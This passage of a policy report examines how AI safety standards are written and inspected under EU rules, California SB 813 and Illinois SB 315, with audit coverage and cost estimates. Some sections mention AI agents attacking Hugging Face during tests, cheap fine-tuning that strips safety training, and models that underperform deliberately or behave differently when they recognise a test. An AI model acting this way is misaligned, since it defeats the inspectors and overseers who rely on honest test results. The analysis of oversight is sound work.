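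Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. It credits the Commission with keeping the standards bodies accountable and reviewing the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The Commission can therefore defend itself well against the charge that it abandoned its duties, but less well against the complaint that the public cannot follow the debate.

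Outsiders get one formal chance to influence the text. Before CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, they hold a public enquiry in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. A counsellor in Lyon could use it to object to the high threshold, but would have to know that the enquiry was open and be able to follow a technical draft without having seen the earlier discussions.

Pressure to finish quickly could weaken these safeguards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the delayed AI standards. Speed matters because companies need the standards, but people outside the committee usually need the most time to read a draft and find an expert who can explain it.

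### When a public body writes the standard

A regulator's authority comes from elected politicians, which gives it a better claim to choose the threshold than any private committee. But the government that appoints the regulator can also tell it which risks to ignore. The political pressure on CAISSI that former officials described to the Associated Press shows how this might happen to a testing centre. If the tests are also secret, voters cannot tell whether officials chose a threshold to protect the public or to please a company.

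Regulated companies can also gain influence over a regulator, which economists call capture. The plan for California's AI commission shows how this can begin before a public body exists. In July 2026 the bill's author agreed to amendments that would have replaced one member, the president of the state's accountancy board, who is a public official, with a practising accountant who represented the profession and had experience of selling assurance on AI. The amendments would also have required the commission to consult accountants and consider their professional bodies' standards where appropriate. These changes had a legitimate purpose, because accountants know a lot about auditing. But counting the two seats for AI businesses, three of the seven members could then have come from businesses with money at stake in the commission's decisions.

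The governor would originally have filled five of the seven seats. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence, and the author agreed to let each house of the legislature fill one seat. That would have left the governor with four appointments, still a majority.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected instead that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice, benchmarks that companies had to meet in practice, or conditions for complying with other laws. The Chamber argued that if the standards affected companies' obligations, the commission should have to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, because it might otherwise write "quasi-regulatory standards" without the usual safeguards.

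Under that Act, a California agency normally has to publish a proposed rule with its reasons, allow at least 45 days for comments and respond to them. A separate state office then checks that the agency had the legal power to make the rule and followed the procedure. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, where the agency has to show that evidence supported its decision. If the commission had chosen the low threshold through this process, the phone company could have argued that 99,000 false alarms would overwhelm its staff, and counsellors could have challenged the company's figures.

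The Chamber's objection was sound, even though it represents businesses that the standards would have affected, and a slow procedure often suits companies that would rather have no rule. A voluntary standard could still have done harm, because the same amendments would have made an audit under a published standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit. A family or a company could have lost a case partly because of a threshold that neither had been able to contest. The Assembly committee took the point seriously and suggested that the commission adopt its standards through the normal rule-making process.

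But the established standards organisations that the Chamber prefers have the same weakness. They don't have to answer every public comment, and a Californian family cannot ask a state court to strike down an ISO standard. A regulator that skips public comment and court review loses much of its advantage over a private committee. The same concern applies to the criteria that California's Government Operations Agency must now write for inspectors, since these will influence which tests the inspectors use.

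### Remedies and what they cost

The EU already pays groups to represent people affected by standards. On average, the Commission gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total of about €4.2 million covers all standards, from toys to machinery, not only AI. The funding has given these groups some influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group writing the standards on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

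However, none of the four groups can vote on the final standard. Giving them votes would make their objections harder to ignore, but someone would have to decide which groups deserve a vote and whom they represent. A consumer group might favour the low threshold because it protects children, while a digital-rights group might oppose it because staff would read private messages. If a government chose only one of them, it would already have influenced the outcome. It could fund both, but adding members who could block a draft would further delay a committee that is already slow.

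Publishing reasons and dissents would cost less. The committee could publish a two-page note with each important threshold, giving the options, the expected errors under each, the reasons for the choice and any dissenting arguments. The note should also name each member's employer and any client with an interest in the result. Some experts would speak less freely, and an engineer might hesitate to contradict an employer in public. The committee could reduce this problem by keeping its discussions private and attributing only final positions. Making the standards free would be harder, because the standards bodies would lose sales. Governments or the companies that rely on the standards would have to replace that income, and whoever paid could gain influence.

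A right of appeal would help people who learn about a bad standard only after it takes effect. EU member states and the European Parliament can already object formally to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. A parent or a charity has no such right and would have to persuade a government to act. But if anyone could appeal, companies with large legal departments could challenge every strict threshold to delay it. A fair compromise would let anyone appeal, keep the standard in force in the meantime, and require an independent panel to decide the case within, say, 90 days.

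AI changes quickly enough to justify expiry dates as well. If a standard lapsed after two years, its writers would have to show that the threshold still made sense for current chatbots. But companies that disliked a standard could block its renewal and wait for it to disappear. Reviews also take up staff time. The July amendments to SB 813 replaced a duty to review every standard at least once a year with a duty to do so "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing its own work. A standard could instead set expiry dates only for the numbers most likely to become outdated, and keep each old number in force until its writers agreed on a new one.

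Public ratification most directly answers the objection that private authors have no mandate. The European Commission already ratifies harmonised standards, and seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. But the Commission believes it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law and its authors followed the required procedure. If the law says only that risk must be "acceptable", either threshold might pass.

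The Commission is also in a weak position to reject a late standard without a replacement ready. In February 2026 it was not planning to write its own "common specifications", although it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Preparing a public alternative would take experts and money, and the work would be wasted if the private standard turned out well. But without an alternative, the private committee knows that rejecting its standard would leave companies with none.

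A legislature could not sensibly vote on every line of a technical standard, but it could vote on the few numbers that matter most. For the phone company's chatbot, the standard's drafters would present the two thresholds and their consequences, including the figures for teenagers who write in slang, and elected members would choose. They might choose badly, for example by demanding that chatbots miss no disclosures, which the company could achieve only by sending every conversation to its staff. If the drafters had published the expected number of false alarms before the vote, voters could at least see what their representatives had chosen.

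## What inspections reach and what they miss

A vote on the alert threshold for the phone company's chatbot protects teenagers only if some rule requires the company to meet that threshold. An inspection scheme's coverage depends on which developers it applies to, which of their systems an inspector examines, which harms the inspector looks for, which stages are inspected (training, internal use, release or later updates), and which people and languages the tests include. A scheme can have good coverage in one of these areas and poor coverage in another.

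| Scheme | Developers or users | Systems | Harms | Stages | People and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers of any size | Hiring tools that carry enough weight in the decision | Unequal selection or scoring rates | Before use, then yearly | Sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or language |
| SB 813, California | Anyone who volunteers | Any AI system or model | Whatever the inspector proposes and the state accepts | No set schedule | None specified |
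| SB 315, Illinois | Developers above two thresholds | Their frontier models | Catastrophes | Yearly audit, which includes rules on release and internal use | The developer lists the languages it supports |
| EU AI Act | Providers of any size that sell in the EU | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Harm to health, safety and rights, and large-scale risks from the most advanced models | Before sale, after major changes and during use | Data for high-risk systems must suit the people who will encounter them |
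| Voluntary frontier reviews | Developers that invite an inspector | Those the developer opens up | Mainly dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Usually one period that the developer agrees to | Left to each agreement |

The European row has the fewest gaps, but it describes companies' legal duties, and most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

### Developers below the thresholds

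The Illinois General Assembly requires audits only of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Training a typical language model takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much data would exceed the threshold.

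A threshold like this is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but it goes out of date. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, then eight months after a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, a developer could match it with half as many and stay within the Illinois threshold. State officials must recommend any updates to the law each year from 2029, but legislators would still have to pass them.

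Revenue is a worse guide to danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world without Illinois requiring an audit. It would only have to publish some basic facts about the model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A fast-growing company also gets extra time. If its revenue first passed $500 million in March 2029, it would become a "large" developer in January 2030 and would have to hire an auditor starting that April.

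The state AI safety laws are very similar, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. A developer too small for one state's main duties is therefore likely to be too small for all three.

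### Models that stay inside the company

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, so an inspection scheme that starts when a product goes on sale would have missed them.

An auditor can correctly conclude that a developer's flagship chatbot is well controlled and still miss the developer's most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A developer may have dozens of models at once, including unfinished versions, research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

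Illinois requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, so the yearly auditor has to look at the subject. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. But the public might never learn that an internal model existed, because these summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests and the developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

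An auditor could look for undisclosed models by checking whether a developer's records account for all the computing power it used. Suppose the developer's chips can perform 2 × 10²⁷ calculations a year and its records account for 95% of them. The missing 5% is 10²⁶ calculations, enough to train a model at the Illinois threshold. To rule out a hidden model of that size, the auditor would need records that account for more than 95% of the calculations. Brundage and colleagues say this kind of accounting is technically hard, and that less intensive audits will probably have to take a company's figures on trust.

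Inspectors who work inside the company would have a better chance of noticing an internal model. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept such inspectors, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked them whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

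### Open-weight models after release

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and train it further. The phone company might do this to teach a model about its tariffs. The extra training could also weaken the model's safeguards, and the original developer would have no way of knowing.

Researchers have known for years that safety training takes little effort to undo. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of it from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service for customising models, which OpenAI could monitor or close, but nobody can shut down a copy of a model on a stranger's computer.

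The Illinois law counts the computing power used for the original training and for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether someone who slightly alters another company's model would therefore count as a frontier developer. Either way, the law would not require an audit of anyone with less than $500 million in revenue. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and removing the safeguards would take only a tiny fraction of that.

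Rules about how models are used deal with altered models much better than rules about the models themselves. New York's formula applies to a hiring tool whether its maker trained the underlying model, licensed it, or downloaded and changed it. But nobody has to register a use such as planning a cyberattack, so the only chance to inspect for that danger is before the developer releases the weights. An inspector could spend a week and a few thousand dollars trying to strip the model's safeguards, then test the altered model. This would show the developer roughly what it was about to release, although a more skilled person might later get further.

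### Disasters and everyday discrimination

SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that State Representative Daniel Didech told NBC News the law was for "some of the worst catastrophic risks".

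Discrimination can do as much damage without meeting this definition. Suppose a hiring tool screens two million applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them because of their race. If each of those 20,000 people loses $50,000 in pay, the total is $1 billion a year. None of it would count in Illinois, because it consists of lost wages from thousands of separate decisions. The phone company's chatbot could also mishandle 200 disclosures of self-harm in a year and still fall far short of the definition.

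MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that all three states' frontier laws focus narrowly on the most severe harms. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with the European code of practice and leading companies' own policies. They found that the two state laws left out harms that arise when people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, while the code and the companies' policies covered them only in part.

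Legislators have a reasonable case for treating disasters separately. A victim of discrimination can sometimes win compensation, and a regulator can correct a biased tool after seeing its results, but neither remedy is much use after a biological attack. The difference in treatment is still odd, because discrimination is far easier to measure. An inspector can count the people a tool selected, yet Illinois requires yearly audits for dangers that inspectors do not know how to measure well. Connecticut's new law covers both frontier models and hiring decisions, but requires no audit of hiring tools.

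New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology considers the law too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. The law's formula also misses discrimination on grounds other than race and sex. If a tool that scores recorded interviews gave low marks to people who stammer, the employer could still publish perfect impact ratios.

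### A pass in which language?

A developer covered by the Illinois law must publish the languages its model supports. The law does not require safety tests in each language, so a developer could list 40 and run every test in English.

Even an inspector who includes other languages may learn little about them. Suppose a tenth of the phone company's teenage customers write in Spanish, so the inspector conducts 30 of the 300 trial conversations in Spanish. If none of the 300 fails, the inspector can rule out an overall failure rate above about 1%, but in Spanish only a rate above about 10%, so the certificate gives Spanish-speaking parents much less assurance than the overall result suggests.

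Fixing this would take 300 conversations in Spanish, or 2,400 in total if the company served customers in eight languages. Software could generate and run most of them cheaply, but the inspector would still need people who know how a distressed teenager writes in each language. A standard could reasonably require all 300 conversations in any language with more than, say, 1,000 teenage users, and require the company to tell users of its other languages that nobody has tested the chatbot in their language.

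### Popular risks and neglected ones

Competing standards can fill each other's gaps, as their supporters might expect, but how well they do so depends on how inspection groups choose which harms to examine. If ten groups could each afford to examine four of 20 kinds of harm and chose at random, about two harms would go unexamined. If all ten groups instead examined the same three fashionable harms and chose only the fourth at random, each fashionable harm would get ten inspections, while about nine of the other 17 would get none.

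Brundage and colleagues found this sort of crowding in a December 2025 survey of the field. Outside assessors mostly measured what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave. They paid comparatively little attention to companies' risk management, safety culture or controls such as user monitoring. The paper itself leaves out some slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis, and its descriptions of the harms auditors should cover omit discrimination.

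A single author could use the same 40 inspections to examine every harm twice. But if that author overlooked five of the 20 harms, no one would inspect any product for those five, and companies would have little reason to look for them. With many standards, a charity or professor might at least write one for a harm that others neglected.

California could find the gaps in its inspection coverage at little cost. Under SB 813, the state agency receives each IVO's methods, with a yearly update, and could publish them in one table to show which harms have no inspector. The law also requires the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for example by accepting a report that a company commissioned for a similar requirement. That would save companies money, but somebody would still have to pay for inspections covering the neglected harms.

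### What each kind of access reveals

An inspector may want to examine a harm and still be unable to, because the evidence is out of reach.

| What the inspector can examine | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Failures and dangerous abilities that appear in ordinary tests | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
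| The model's internals, with safeguards switched off | Whether safe answers come from the model or from a filter, and signs that it is deliberately underperforming | What staff do with the results, and models the inspector has not heard of |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company ran the tests it described, hid bad results or ignored warnings | Anything nobody recorded, and a consistent lie |

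Two versions of the phone company's chatbot could both mishandle 1% of disclosures even if the model in one gets 99% right and the model in the other gets only 80% right, because the second has a separate filter that catches 95% of the model's mistakes (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). An inspector who sees only the final answers cannot tell the two apart. If an engineer later loosens the filter to catch only half of the mistakes, the second chatbot's failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. An inspector who had tested that chatbot with the filter off would have seen this risk in advance.

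Neither test would reveal whether staff act on the chatbot's alerts, so the inspector still needs records and interviews.

Inspectors with the best access may also avoid awkward subjects to keep it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Johnson that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but it matches METR's admission that worry about discouraging other companies influenced some of its drafting. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a useful distinction, because a company can give inspectors access without showing that anyone examined the right thing.

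### How many inspectors, and at what cost

There is no agreed count of the people who could inspect a frontier developer, partly because there is no agreed qualification. Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. The number is a very rough guide to the size of the field, since many of the signatories could not lead an audit and some capable people will not have signed.

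The workload is easier to estimate. METR's review of research speed at Anthropic covered one question at one company and took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If a review of all the main risks took four times as long, ten developers would need about 24 full-time inspectors. Finding them may be harder than the number suggests, because they would have to include biologists, security experts and people who can interpret a model's internals.

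Everyday systems need far more inspectors than frontier systems do, but those inspectors can have more common skills. If inspecting each of 10,000 chatbots and hiring tools took one person two weeks a year, the work would occupy about 435 people. Training them would probably do more for the average person than adding another team of frontier specialists.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight might cost several million dollars a year.

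Independence rules make the shortage worse. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may raise concerns about independence. An inspection firm whose clients paid equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%, and all the firms would have to share only a handful of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could also work for companies outside the frontier. The second option looks better because it would give firms a reason to inspect hiring tools and customer-service chatbots too.

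Illinois's first audits fall due in 2028, which leaves just over a year to find people to do them.

### When a report goes out of date

An inspector might take six weeks to test the phone company's chatbot and write a report. If the company updates the chatbot every month, the report will describe an old version by the time it appears. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of the next 11 updates does so is about 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). The company could still be displaying last year's certificate after those updates.

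The company doesn't even have to change the model. It could rewrite the chatbot's instructions, give it a memory of earlier conversations, connect it to a new tool or relax a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They propose inspecting each part of a company as often as it changes: a thorough review of management once or twice a year, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

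For the phone company, this could mean a yearly visit to interview staff and trial conversations run automatically after every update. The inspector would suspend the certificate if the failure rate rose or the company replaced the model without telling anyone. The inspector could detect a replacement by comparing statistical patterns in the chatbot's answers with those of the version it had tested. This monitoring costs much less than repeating the whole inspection, even if the inspector keeps replacing the trial conversations.

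The laws are less demanding. Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, even if the vendor updates the tool the next day. In Illinois, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer could make 20 small changes and end up with a very different model without publishing a new report.

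### What small developers can afford

Lowering the thresholds would close some of these gaps, but critics usually object that small companies could not afford an audit. A $300,000 audit costs 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold and 15% for a start-up with $2 million in sales. Many start-ups would close or move, and large developers would face less competition.

This is a good argument against giving every company the same audit, but it doesn't justify exempting small companies. A company with three employees can run a chatbot with a million teenage users. For everyday products, deciding which ones to inspect by the number of people at risk is fairer than deciding by revenue, and the inspection can be much smaller than a frontier audit. If a counsellor needs ten minutes to grade each of the 300 trial conversations, the grading takes 50 hours and costs $5,000 at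 $100 an hour. A small company could also rely on its model supplier's audit for the parts it cannot examine itself. The EU already requires notified bodies to consider a small provider's size when setting their fees.

Models that might cause a disaster need a different rule, because a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large developer's. A government could give every fairly capable model a short screening test and require a full audit only if the results were worrying. If screening cost $20,000 per model and three of 50 models went on to a $500,000 audit, the total would be $2.5 million, compared with $25 million for auditing all 50. Screening would miss some dangerous abilities that a longer audit would find. But most of the 50 models would otherwise get no outside inspection, and at this price the government could itself pay for the screening.
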